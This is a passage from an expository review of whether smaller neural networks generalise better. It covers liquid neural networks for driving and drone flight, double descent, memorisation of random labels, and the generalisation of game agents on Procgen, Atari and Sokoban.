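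Hasani plots the crashes as a bar chart and describes the NCP as "significantly more resilient" to rising noise than the other three networks. In his examples at the highest noise level, the LSTM and the convolutional network drove the car off the road. However, he lists one training run per network for this test. An LSTM trained from a different random start might have crashed more or less often over its two laps.

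The NCP did not overfit less by the usual measure. Its squared error was 1.15 on its training data and 5.09 on driving data that Hasani had held back, a gap of 3.94. The CT-RNN's errors were 1.77 and 4.62, so it had a smaller gap and predicted new driving better, yet it was less resilient to noise. The LSTM had the lowest error on held-back data, 3.70, but its gap is uncertain because the thesis gives the LSTM and the convolutional network the same training error and stopping point, which may be a copying mistake. Lechner and colleagues also note that the LSTM did best in the offline test but failed to drive properly under disturbance.

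### Hasani's causal explanation

Hasani attributes the NCP's robustness to what it learned about the causes of good steering. Keeping to a lane depends on the last few seconds of road. A purely convolutional network has no memory, so it cannot smooth over a corrupted image. An LSTM can carry information for a long time, and Hasani suggests that it picks up accidental long-term patterns in the training data. The NCP has a memory, but a shorter one. During training, the signal that links an error to earlier images fades quickly as it passes back through the liquid neurons. Engineers usually consider this fading, called the vanishing gradient, a defect, but here it biases the network towards recent images.

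His evidence comes mainly from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that contributed most to the output of the convolutional layers. The NCP's maps highlighted the road's horizon. The LSTM's and the convolutional network's maps mostly highlighted the roadsides, and the CT-RNN's shifted with the lighting. Hasani also used a standard image-similarity index to compare maps of the same 200 images with and without noise, and the NCP's maps changed least.

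These observations are consistent with his explanation but don't test it. A test would change one supposed cause at a time, for example by repainting the roadside but not the road, and measure whether the steering changes. The account of memory is also hard to reconcile with the training, because Hasani trained all the recurrent networks on sequences of 16 images, which cover about half a second. An LSTM would be unlikely to learn accidental patterns over many seconds from such short clips. Its state could still drift during a long drive, as his clipping of the states implies, but that would be instability rather than a mistake about causes.

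Slower training of the NCP's front end, which is the part the maps describe, might also account for some of the difference between the maps. Hasani tuned the learning rates separately and settled on a rate for that front end that was 20 times lower than the one for the other networks. None of these explanations depends on the number of parameters.

### Separating size from wiring and neuron type

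The car test changed the kind of neuron, the wiring and the size of the control network at once. Hasani's offline test included more variants. He divided about five hours of driving around Boston in dry, wet and snowy weather into ten parts, and trained each network ten times, leaving out a different part for testing each time. The table gives average squared errors. In the sparse LSTMs, training forced 95% of the weights to zero.

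| Network | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| NCP, 19 neurons | 0.43 | 3.22 |
| Same neurons, randomly wired | 2.12 | 5.19 |
| Same neurons, fully connected | 2.41 | 5.18 |
| LSTM, 19 units | 0.16 | 3.38 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 0.19 | 3.17 |
| Sparse LSTM, 19 units | 1.05 | 3.68 |
| Sparse LSTM, 64 units | 0.29 | 3.25 |
| CT-RNN, 19 units | 0.44 | 3.62 |
| CT-RNN, 64 units | 0.23 | 3.43 |
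| Sparse CT-RNN, 19 units | 0.77 | 4.03 |
| Sparse CT-RNN, 64 units | 0.40 | 3.72 |
| Convolutional network | 1.41 | 4.28 |

Four pairs of networks in this table differ only in the number of units, and in every pair the network with 64 units had a lower test error than the one with 19. Making a network sparse also raised its test error in all four cases. The differences are small compared with the variation between the ten parts, where the standard deviations are around 4, so they do not establish that larger is better. But they also do not support the idea that shrinking a driving network improves it.

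The sparse LSTM with 64 units is the closest thing to a conventional network of the NCP's size. It keeps five per cent of its weights, or about 1,200, compared with the NCP's 1,065 parameters, and the two test errors are almost equal. So at this size, the liquid neurons and worm-like layout brought no visible gain on clean images. They may still have helped with noise, but Hasani tested only the 64-unit LSTM and CT-RNN in the car, so nobody knows how a 19-unit or sparse LSTM would have handled the noisy laps.

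Wiring made the largest difference. The randomly wired version presumably lacks the NCP's division into layers, since the NCP also picks its individual connections at random. This version and the fully connected one, which has the same neurons as the NCP but more synapses, had much higher test errors than the NCP. Their training errors were also much higher, so they failed to fit the data rather than overfitting it. The fully connected version even had a slightly smaller generalisation gap than the NCP, 2.77 against 2.79.

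In an earlier experiment, *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) took the circuit that makes the worm move when someone taps its dish. They kept its wiring of 11 neurons and 28 synapses and searched for parameter values that would control simulated tasks. They compared it with ten random circuits that had the same numbers of neurons and synapses, so size cannot explain the differences in score. With failed runs included, the worm's circuit averaged 866 on balancing a pole, and the random circuits averaged 138. The scores were 92 and 54 on driving a weak car up a hill, and 2,891 and 1,743 on the half-cheetah.

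Hasani and colleagues also tried fully connected networks with as many units as the worm's circuit. A multilayer network did about as well as the worm's circuit on the pole (1,177 against 1,169 in this comparison) and slightly better on the hill. An LSTM did best on the hill but averaged only 629 on the pole. The worm's circuit clearly led only on the half-cheetah, with 2,587 against 1,589 for the LSTM and 1,272 for the multilayer network. The networks have equal numbers of units but different numbers of parameters, because the worm's circuit leaves out 77% of the possible connections. Its half-cheetah score is also well below that of Rajeswaran and colleagues' linear policies, although differences in the simulator and training make the comparison rough.

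The 2018 study contains little evidence on robustness. The researchers trained the circuit to park a simulated rover and then ran it on a real one, which parked reasonably well. This shows that a circuit this small can transfer from simulation to hardware, but the researchers do not describe trying the same transfer with a larger network.

### Drones in unfamiliar surroundings

Drones offered a harder test of generalisation than noisy images on a familiar track. In *Robust Flight Navigation Out of Distribution with Liquid Neural Networks*, Chahine and colleagues (2023) trained networks to fly a drone to a target and tested them in seasons and places missing from the training data. In *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks*, Quach, Chahine and colleagues (2024) conclude from that work that a newer kind of liquid network generalised best and that the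 LSTM was the strongest of the conventional recurrent networks, so they chose these two for a follow-up in which the networks trained entirely in simulation.

The newer network, called closed-form continuous-time or CfC, replaces the step-by-step solution of a differential equation with a direct formula:

$$x(t)=\sigma(-f\,t)\odot g+\big[1-\sigma(-f\,t)\big]\odot h$$

Three small networks compute f, g and h from the current input and state, t is the elapsed time, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The state is a blend of g and h, weighted equally at t = 0. If f is positive, the blend moves towards h as time passes, and a larger f makes it move faster. The input therefore controls the speed of change, as in the driving network. Because the formula includes time, the network can also process images that arrive at irregular intervals.

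Quach and colleagues photographed an indoor flight room with a phone and built a realistic model of it by Gaussian splatting, a method that represents a scene as millions of soft coloured blobs and can draw it from any viewpoint. They then added red and blue spheres to the model. The drone had to approach a sphere, stop in front of it, and turn left for red or right for blue. The networks learned by imitating a conventional controller that performed the task perfectly in simulation. Many demonstrations started with the sphere at the edge of the picture so the networks would learn to correct a bad approach. The training varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of the images but used the same room throughout.

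All the liquid networks had 34 neurons. The LSTM had just over 300,000 parameters, about 25 times as many as each liquid network, so each liquid network had roughly 12,000. Every network also had a convolutional front end, so the complete systems may have been closer in size. One liquid network trained on images at varying rates between 1 and 10 per second, and the others at a constant 3 or 9. The LSTM trained at 3 images per second, near the rate at which the drone's computer ran. The table shows how often each network handled a single sphere correctly.

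| Test | Liquid, varying rate | Liquid, 3 per second | Liquid, 9 per second | LSTM, 3 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated room, 100 runs | 96% | 79% | 64% | 72% |
| Real room, 40 flights | 75% | 55% | 55% | 12.5% |
| Campus lawn, 40 flights | 50% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

The fairest comparison is between the liquid network and the LSTM that were both trained at 3 images per second. They did about equally well in the simulated room. In the real room, the liquid network succeeded in 22 of 40 flights and the LSTM in 5, a difference too large to attribute to chance. On the lawn, Quach and colleagues flew only the LSTM and their best liquid network, which differed in design and also had the advantage of training with varied timing. That liquid network also completed a course of five targets in a row at another outdoor site.

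These results are good evidence that the liquid networks transferred better. The larger network may have overfitted to the simulated images, since it lost most of its success when the images changed. But a difference in how the two designs respond to real motion and timing could have produced the same results. Testing an LSTM with about 12,000 parameters, or a liquid network with 300,000, would help distinguish these explanations, but neither was among the four networks that Quach and colleagues flew.

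Their liquid networks do show that small size is not enough. In an earlier round of tests with plainer graphics, they let each network fly from target to target until it failed or reached 100 targets. The liquid network trained at 3 images per second reached 83 targets on average. The one trained at 9 reached 2.3, hardly more than the LSTM's 1.4. Both liquid networks had 34 neurons and learned from the same flight paths, and they differed only in how often the training data sampled those paths. A mismatch between the training rate and the rate in flight removed almost all of the small network's advantage.

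The driving study has the same gap, because Hasani's liquid networks all had nineteen neurons, just as those of Quach and colleagues all had 34. The only variation in size was the fully connected version of the driving network, which had more synapses and could not fit its training data well. Neither study shows whether a designer should build a liquid network with 34 neurons or 340.

### Liquid networks and LSTMs with equally many units

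*Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition* (Thu, Oo and Supnithi, 2026), by a separate group, comes closer to isolating the effect of the type of neuron. It compares CfC networks and LSTMs that have the same front ends and the same number of units, between 128 and 256 depending on the task. The networks had to recognise digits recorded by a motion-sensitive camera, sketches stored as pen strokes, and lines of handwriting. They also had to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, from hospital records. To test robustness, the researchers removed some time steps from the input, as a failing sensor might.

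They report that the liquid networks made better use of their parameters throughout, but they claim greater robustness only for data that are naturally sequences in time and for clinical records with many missing values. The liquid formula takes account of the time between inputs, so an advantage on such data would be expected. For the sepsis task, Thu and colleagues also gave both types of network the time since the last measurement as an extra input. Quach and colleagues had ruled out irregular timing for their LSTM because it treats all intervals as equal, but an extra input of this kind would have let them test the LSTM on irregularly timed data.

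Holding the number of units constant removes one explanation for the liquid networks' robustness, but it does not equalise the parameter counts. An LSTM with 128 units that receives 4,096 features, as in the digit task, needs about 2.2 million parameters for its four sets of weights. A CfC network's parameter count depends on the size of the networks that compute f, g and h. A liquid network can therefore have fewer parameters than an LSTM with the same number of units, so a robustness test between the two changes both the type of neuron and the parameter count.

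## How test error changes as a network grows on fixed data

The driving and drone studies changed a network's wiring or type of neuron along with its size. The effect of size is easier to isolate in image classification, because a researcher can widen one architecture step by step and train every version on the same pictures. On the classical view of bias and variance, test error should fall as the network grows, then rise without falling again once the network can fit noise. Experiments since 2016 have contradicted the prediction of a permanent rise, although large networks still overfit under some conditions, especially when data are scarce or badly labelled.

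### Networks that can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested how much noise ordinary image classifiers can fit. They used the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as frogs and lorries. They replaced every training label with a class drawn at random, so a network could get the labels right only by memorising them. They kept all the training settings they had used with the true labels. The results below are for training without regularisation.

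| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

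All four networks also fitted the true labels perfectly. Their generalisation gaps were between 14 and 49 points with true labels and about 90 points with random ones. Each network had the same number of parameters in both cases, so parameter count cannot explain why it generalised with true labels but not with random ones. Parameter count does not explain the differences between architectures either, since the network with the most parameters scored 33 points lower on new pictures than the slightly smaller Inception.

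*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains how this conflicts with the classical account. If these networks could in effect learn only simple functions, the gap between training and test error would have to be small whatever the labels. Random labels can't be predicted on new pictures, so a small gap would mean many errors on the training pictures too, but the networks made almost none there.

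A network does not need to be very large to memorise a dataset. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can reproduce any set of n output values for n inputs of d numbers each. Their cropped CIFAR-10 pictures contain 2,352 numbers each, so about 102,000 weights would be enough for 50,000 pictures with one output value each. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and in the experiment ordinary training found such weights in somewhat larger networks.

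These networks were able to memorise noise, but they still generalised when trained on real labels, some of them well. The usual argument for small models assumes that a network with this ability will generalise worse. When Zhang and colleagues randomised a growing share of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, including the noise, and their test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing.

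Regularisation explains only part of the success on real labels. On CIFAR-10, random cropping and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) together raised the Inception network's test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%. The benefit was larger on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million training photographs in a thousand classes, where a full set of regularisers raised accuracy from 59.8% to 77.8%. But the ImageNet network still memorised 91% of random labels when trained with two of those regularisers, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training).

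### Double descent

*Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) covers a wider range of model sizes than Zhang and colleagues, who compared a few networks of similar size. It reports that as models grow, test error falls, rises to a peak and then falls again, a pattern it names double descent. The peak lies near the interpolation threshold, the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

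Their clearest case is a model that applies fixed random wave functions to each picture and trains only a linear layer on the resulting features, much like the RBF policies that Rajeswaran and colleagues used for simulated robots. They trained it on 10,000 pictures of handwritten digits. As they added features, test error first fell and then rose, in the classical U-shape. At 10,000 features, the model fitted every training picture but was useless for recognising new digits. With more features, test error fell again and ended below the lowest error reached with fewer than 10,000 features.

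An ordinary network with one hidden layer gave a similar curve. Belkin and colleagues trained it on 4,000 digits with ten outputs each, so it had 40,000 numbers to fit. A network with H hidden units had 795H + 10 parameters, and the threshold appeared at about 50 units, where the parameter count reached 40,000.

Every model beyond the threshold fits the training data perfectly, so training error cannot explain why the larger ones predict better. Belkin and colleagues suggest that they do so because a larger model contains more functions that pass through all the data points, including smoother ones, and many training methods favour the smooth ones. In one illustration, they fitted ten points perfectly with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The size of the coefficients, adjusted for the number of features, was about 695 for the smaller model and 159 for the larger, whose curve was visibly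 smoother. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues argue in *Deep Double Descent* (2019) that effectively only one model fits the data at the threshold, and that forcing it to fit even slightly wrong labels ruins its behaviour everywhere else.

Double descent makes comparisons between two sizes hard to interpret. If a researcher tests one network at the bottom of the first dip and a larger one near the peak, the smaller one has lower test error. If the larger network is far beyond the peak instead, it may have the lower error. A study of size therefore needs to test several sizes and report training error, which shows roughly where each network lies relative to the threshold.

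### Label noise, training time and the amount of data

Counting parameters locates the threshold only roughly. Belkin and colleagues estimate that fitting ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, one for each combination of picture and class. Yet Zhang and colleagues' network fitted 95% of random labels on ImageNet with far fewer. Part of the reason may be that fitting a label requires only that its class has the highest output, whereas the estimate assumes that every output must match a target.

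Nakkiran and colleagues define the threshold by what training achieves. The effective model complexity of a training procedure T is the largest number of examples on which it reaches almost zero training error:

$$\text{EMC}(T)=\max\big\{\,n:\ \mathbb{E}\big[\text{training error of } T \text{ on } n \text{ examples}\big]\le\varepsilon\,\big\}$$

The procedure includes the architecture, the training algorithm and the number of steps. ε is a small tolerance, which the researchers set at 0.1 without claiming a principled reason. This is one way to measure effective capacity. Suppose a network can fit 20,000 pictures after a short training run and 80,000 after a long one. With 50,000 training pictures, it starts below the threshold and ends above it, although its parameter count never changes.

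They hypothesise that increasing a model's effective complexity (EMC) lowers test error when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may raise it when the two are close. They cannot yet predict how close the two must be for error to rise. To test the hypothesis, they trained residual networks, a common convolutional design in which shortcuts carry signals past some layers, at many widths and for up to 4,000 passes over the data.

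Label noise (wrong labels in the training data) made the peak much higher. On CIFAR-10 with correct labels, the residual networks' test error only levelled off near the threshold, but it peaked there when the researchers replaced a fraction of the labels with wrong ones. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes and only 500 training pictures for each, a peak appeared even without added noise. Changes that made the training data harder to fit, such as adding label noise, more examples or randomly altered copies of the pictures, moved the peak towards larger networks.

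Training time mattered in a similar way. Networks too small to fit the data kept improving as training went on. For medium-sized networks that only just fitted the data by the end, test error fell and then rose, so stopping early was better. The largest networks showed a full double descent during training, with test error falling, rising as they began to fit the noise, and falling again. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* (2022) reports a similar division for convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. Only networks wider than the threshold showed the second fall, while narrower ones could not lower their test error within 4,000 passes.

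This second fall over training time depends on label noise. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) varied the share of wrong labels from zero to 10%, with ten runs for each combination of noise and network width. Below 2.5% noise, there was no double descent over training time at any width, while at 10% it was strong in the wider networks. Test error may therefore show no peak during training on cleanly labelled data.

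Regularisation can also hide the peak. Belkin and colleagues explain that it can stop a model from fitting the data exactly and lower its effective capacity, so a well-regularised network may improve steadily with size where an unregularised one would get worse before improving. This may bear on why Zhao and colleagues disagree with Bukharin and colleagues about the width of policies, but both studies measured performance under changed conditions and neither located a threshold.

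More training data can raise test error near the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues trained transformers, the architecture behind most language models, to translate German into English. Models of some sizes had higher test error when trained on 18,000 sentence pairs than on 4,000. These models were past the threshold for the smaller dataset but close to it for the larger one. In most settings, extra data lowered the error.

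### A worked example in least squares

In linear regression it is possible to calculate the peak exactly. Suppose that an output y depends on p features x through

$$y = x\cdot\beta + \text{noise}$$

The features are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The coefficient vector β, which is the signal, has length 1 however many features there are. A researcher calculates an estimate β̂ from n = 100 samples. The expected squared error on a new sample is the unavoidable noise variance, 1, plus the excess error, which is the squared distance between β̂ and β. Always predicting zero gives an excess error of 1, which is a useful baseline.

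With fewer features than samples, ordinary least squares has one solution. With more features than samples, infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. The minimum-norm solution is the shortest of them:

$$\hat\beta = X^{\top}(XX^{\top})^{-1}y$$

Here X is the table of data, with one row per sample. Suppose there is one sample, with features 3 and 4 and output 5. The coefficients (−5, 5) fit it, since 3 × (−5) + 4 × 5 = 5, and their length is about 7.1. The coefficients (0.6, 0.8) also fit it, and their length is 1, the shortest possible. They are a multiple of the sample's features, (3, 4). Gradient descent that starts from zero reaches the same answer without a penalty on length, because each step adds a multiple of some training sample, as Zhang and colleagues point out for linear models.

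Variance here means the error caused by noise in the training outputs, with the measured features held fixed. Its average is p/(n − p − 1) below the threshold and n/(p − n − 1) above it. The squared bias, the error that would remain without noise, is zero below the threshold and 1 − n/p above it.

| Features (p) | Variance | Squared bias | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
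| 90 | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 |
| 110 | 11.11 | 0.09 | 11.20 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |

Between 99 and 101 features, the expected error is infinite. Near the threshold, some combinations of samples have almost identical features but different noise in their outputs, and only very large coefficients can reproduce the difference. With many more features, every sample is clearly distinct. A sample with 1,000 features has a squared length of about 1,000, so fitting one unit of noise adds only about 1/1,000 to the squared length of the coefficients. A hundred samples together add about 0.1, close to the 0.11 in the table. The model still fits all the noise, but this adds little error to new predictions.

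Bias grows because the minimum-norm solution is always a combination of the training samples, and 100 samples span only 100 of the p directions in which the signal could lie. With 1,000 features, the solution captures on average only a tenth of the squared signal.

Above the threshold, the total error falls towards 1 but stays above it, so even the largest model does slightly worse than always predicting zero. A model whose ten features contained the whole signal would have an excess error of 10/89, or about 0.11. Its variance would be almost the same as that of the 1,000-feature model, but it would have no bias. A small model therefore has much lower error if its designer knows which few features matter.

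Designers often don't know which features carry the signal, so a small model may leave out part of it. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (2019) gives formulas for this case in the limit of large samples. The model can't use the missing features' part of the signal, and that part acts as extra noise in training. Suppose the signal is stronger, with a squared length of 10, and spread evenly over 1,000 features. A model with only 50 of them has an excess error of about 20, while the full model's is 9.1. Always predicting zero gives 10, so the full model is only slightly better than that.

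A much bigger improvement comes from features that suit the task. Suppose the earlier signal of length 1 comes entirely from one of 1,000 features, and that this feature varies ten times as widely as each of the others, with its coefficient reduced to keep its effect on the output the same. The minimum-norm solution now relies mainly on this feature, since a small coefficient on it has a large effect. It recovers about 92% of the coefficient, up from about 10%, and by a rough calculation the excess error falls from 1.01 to about 0.13 with the same number of parameters. In a neural network, the architecture and the training of the early layers determine the features, so two networks of equal size can differ as much as these two regressions.

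When two models use different features, the one with the shorter coefficient vector does not always predict better. Zhang and colleagues fitted a training set of handwritten digits exactly with a minimum-norm model and got a test error of 1.2%. When they first processed the images with filters that respond to edges and textures, the error halved, although the length of the coefficient vector rose from about 220 to 390.

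### Measuring capacity from learned features

Recent theory tries to measure the complexity of the function that a network has learned. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, bound the generalisation gap of a fully connected network by a quantity calculated from its features, the values that each layer passes to the next. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound is

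$$\text{test loss}-\text{training loss}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{l}(d_l+d_{l-1})\,d_{\text{eff},\,l-1}}$$

Here d_l is the width of layer l, and d_eff is the effective dimension of the features that enter it, roughly the number of directions in which they vary appreciably. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. If its incoming features vary in all 1,000 directions, it adds 2,000 × 1,000 = 2 million to the sum. If they vary in only five, it adds 2,000 × 5 = 10,000. The effective dimensionality that Wilson discusses is a similar idea applied to the curvature of the training loss.

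In Li and Xu's experiments, the measured complexity fell as networks grew, and in a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 most layers had an effective dimension near zero. The bound on the gap between training and test error can therefore be smaller for a larger network than for a smaller one. However, the general form of the bound depends on the features of unseen data as well as those of the training data. A version that uses only the training data needs an extra condition, and Li and Xu leave open the question of when that condition holds. A small bound on the gap also does not guarantee accuracy.

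A network with more parameters can also have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy when the architectures differ. Zhouluo (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Data Scale, Model Complexity, and Input Modalities*, trained a fully connected network with 2.1 million parameters and a residual network with 11.2 million on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, without regularisation. The smaller network reached over 97.5% accuracy in training but 54.7% on the test pictures, a gap of about 43 points. The larger one reached 85.6% on the test pictures, so its gap was at most 14.4 points. The larger network's convolutions suit photographs, whereas a fully connected network has to learn patterns separately at each position.

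### Large models on scarce data

Within one family of architectures, smaller networks can do better when there are few training examples. Zhouluo also compared residual networks of different depths on nested subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table gives test accuracies for the smallest network (18 layers, about 11 million parameters) and the largest (152 layers, about 58 million parameters).

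| Training pictures | CIFAR-10, 18 layers | CIFAR-10, 152 layers | CIFAR-100, 18 layers | CIFAR-100, 152 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 64.0% | 59.1% | 28.1% | 16.9% |
| 10,000 | 73.8% | 71.1% | 34.5% | 30.3% |
| 20,000 | 79.5% | 79.1% | 46.0% | 42.3% |
| 30,000 | 82.4% | 83.5% | 54.4% | 51.2% |
| 50,000 | 85.6% | 86.4% | 60.0% | 57.9% |

The small network's lead was largest with 5,000 pictures, and on CIFAR-10 it disappeared as data increased. Each result comes from a single run, and Zhouluo reports each network's best test accuracy at any point in training, which overstates how well they all perform. In another part of the study, the 18-layer network scored 86.8% on the full CIFAR-10 set, apparently with the same settings, so differences of about a point mean little. The leads of 5 and 11 points on the smallest subsets are harder to dismiss, but they may partly reflect the difficulty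 of training very deep networks without the usual regularisation.

Kim (2026), in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, ran a more careful test on Atari video games. A world model is a network that predicts what a game will show next from recent screens and actions, so that a policy can practise inside the predictions. For each of 26 games, Kim collected 100,000 transitions (steps from one screen to the next), or about two hours of play. A trained policy played the games, acting mostly at random at first and less so later. Kim trained transformers with 2 to 96 layers, or about 6 million to 300 million parameters, and repeated the training eight times for each size.

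Each training step used 16 sequences of 144 transitions, and the stopping rule let every run continue for at least 100,000 steps. Even the shortest run therefore went over the scarce data roughly 2,300 times. Kim judged each model by its validation loss, the error of its predictions on held-back data, and sorted the games by how that loss changed with depth.

| Effect of adding layers | Number of games | Example |
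|---|---|---|
| Improvement, then lasting harm | 6 | Amidar |
| Improvement, then harm, then improvement | 2 | Pong |
| Steady improvement | 12 | Assault |
| No further change beyond a small size | 6 | Freeway |

In Amidar, a maze game with several enemies, models with 8 to 12 layers predicted best, and the 8-layer model beat the 96-layer one. In Assault, a shooting game, larger models were always better. Four layers were enough for Freeway, where cars cross the screen at constant speeds. Pong showed a full double descent. Its loss fell up to 8 layers, rose from 12 to 48, and was lowest at 96, so testing only up to 48 layers would have made Pong look like Amidar.

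Kim attributes these differences to how hard each game's next screen is to predict from so little data, and says the Amidar models had not yet reached the interpolation threshold. But training loss was close to zero for Amidar models with four or more layers, and by Nakkiran and colleagues' definition, models that fit their training data this well should already be past the threshold. The low training loss also makes it less likely that the deepest models failed to train, so overfitting is still the most likely reason for their worse predictions. It is unknown whether predictions on Amidar would improve again with a model much larger than 96 layers, as they did with the largest model on Pong.

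Kim also found this harm in play, after training policies of the same design and size inside different world models and testing them in the real games. Policies trained in a 12-layer model of Amidar scored significantly higher than those trained in a 48-layer model. In DemonAttack, one of the games where larger models predicted better, policies trained in a 48-layer model did better than those trained in a 24-layer one. The experiment varied the size of the world model, not the policy, so it gives no evidence on whether the policy itself should be small.

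When one model was trained on all 26 games, increasing its size no longer worsened its predictions. Once these joint models were large enough to fit their training data, larger ones predicted every game as well as or better than smaller ones, up to about 1.2 billion parameters. However, in the four games for which Kim compared them directly, a 24-layer model trained on one game predicted it better than a joint model of the same depth and width.

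Joint training changed the amount of data as well as its variety. The 26 games supplied 2.6 million transitions, so the largest joint model had about 460 parameters per transition, compared with about 3,000 for the largest single-game model. A joint model several times larger might still do worse. To separate variety from quantity, Kim kept the total at 100,000 transitions and replaced half of the Amidar data with data from another game. With Amidar alone, each model's lowest validation loss rose sharply between 12 and 24 layers. With half the data from Assault, predictions for Amidar kept improving up to 48 layers and got worse only at 96. Data from Gopher, a game in which larger models had also done worse, delayed the rise much less. Kim calls these results preliminary because they cover two pairs of games with four runs each, but they suggest that the size at which a model starts to overfit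 depends on the content of its training data as well as the amount.

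## Game agents tested on levels they have never seen

Kim's held-back data came from the same Atari games as the training data. Game-playing agents, which are programs that choose their actions with a learned policy, need a stricter test. A classic video game presents almost the same situations every time, so an agent can score well by memorising a sequence of moves without learning how to play.

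A level-generating program uses random numbers to place walls, enemies and rewards, so it can produce an almost endless supply of levels with the same rules. A researcher trains an agent on a fixed number of them, say 500, and tests it on new ones. The training and test levels come from the same source, so the difference between the average scores is a generalisation gap that doesn't include any effect of distribution shift. The researcher can also add training levels until the gap closes, to find out how much variety the agent must train on.

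*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) showed how misleading a test on familiar levels can be. The researchers trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, roughly as in Atari games. Each episode started at the first level, moved to the next when the agent completed one, and ended when the agent failed. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

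### Sixteen games at several network sizes

The games in that experiment come from Procgen, a set of sixteen that Cobbe and colleagues built at the AI company OpenAI. In CoinRun, a character crosses chasms and dodges enemies to reach a coin. In Maze, a mouse looks for cheese, and in StarPilot, a spaceship shoots at enemies while avoiding their fire. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and chooses among 15 actions.

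To average over games with different scoring systems, the researchers rescale the return R, the total reward in an episode:

$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

R_min is the score of a policy that cannot see the screen, and R_max is the best possible score or an estimate of it. In CoinRun these are 5 and 10, so an agent that averages 8 points gets a normalised score of 0.6.

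Cobbe and colleagues first varied the number of training levels from 100 to 100,000 and kept the network the same. Agents overfitted strongly to small sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, adding levels beyond a certain point also raised the training score. Image classifiers usually do worse on their training set as it grows, because more pictures are harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, in which skills learned on some levels help the agent with others.

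They then compared four networks. Three had the same residual convolutional design, with the number of channels (feature detectors) in each layer multiplied by 1, 2 or 4. Each pair of input and output channels has its own weights, so multiplying the channels by k multiplies the parameters by about k², and the widest network had about 16 times as many parameters as the narrowest. The fourth was a smaller, simpler network often used for Atari games. Cobbe and colleagues reduced the learning rate for the wider networks in proportion to 1/√k. They also tried other changes to the training settings but found no obvious gains.

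Larger networks learned significantly faster when trained on the full range of levels, and scored significantly higher on new levels after training on only 500. The benefit varied in size between games, and each result is an average of three runs. The small Atari network almost completely failed to learn even the training levels, so its result is weak evidence about overfitting.

This is good evidence that larger networks can play unfamiliar levels better, but it has two limits. First, the measure of generalisation was the score on new levels, which can rise because an agent has learned the game better in training, even if the gap between its scores on training levels and new levels stays the same. Second, every network trained for 200 million steps, although the computation per step grows roughly in proportion to the parameter count. A small network given the same total computation as a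 large one could have trained for many more steps.

### Sokoban and the generalisation gap

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. One wrong push can make a level unsolvable, so the player has to plan ahead. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues generated a million levels with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid and kept 100,000 of them for testing. They then measured the gap between performance on the training levels and on the test levels for two sizes of network.

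Their networks consist of convolutional LSTM modules. Each module has the gates of an ordinary LSTM, but its memory is laid out as a grid that matches the puzzle. The network stacks D of these modules and runs the whole stack N times before each move:

$$s_t=\underbrace{f(f(\dots f(s_{t-1},i_t)\dots,i_t),i_t)}_{N\ \text{times}}$$

Here s is the memory, i_t is the processed picture of the puzzle, and f is one pass through the stack. Each pass uses the same weights, so raising N adds computation but no parameters, while raising D adds both. The small network ran one module once, and the large one ran a stack of three modules three times.

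The large network generalised better than the small one whether they trained on 900,000 levels, 10,000 or 1,000. With 10,000 training levels, the share of levels the large network solved was 6.5 percentage points lower on the test set than on the training set, compared with 33.5 points lower for the small network. The small network's gap also grew more as the number of training levels fell, although scarce data are usually expected to harm large networks most. Guez and colleagues found a very similar pattern in Boxworld, a game about opening coloured boxes in the right order.

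When trained on only 1,000 levels, the networks solved a smaller share of their training levels than when trained on more. An agent can memorise a solution only after finding one, and a more varied set includes easier levels to start from. Exploration, however, cannot fully explain the large network's advantage. Guez and colleagues also trained both networks to copy an expert's moves, which removes the need to explore. On small datasets, the two had similar training errors, but the large one better predicted the expert's moves on new levels.

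The large network was also more robust to a distribution shift. On levels with seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5% and stayed above 90%, while the small network's fell by 18.5%, to below 80%.
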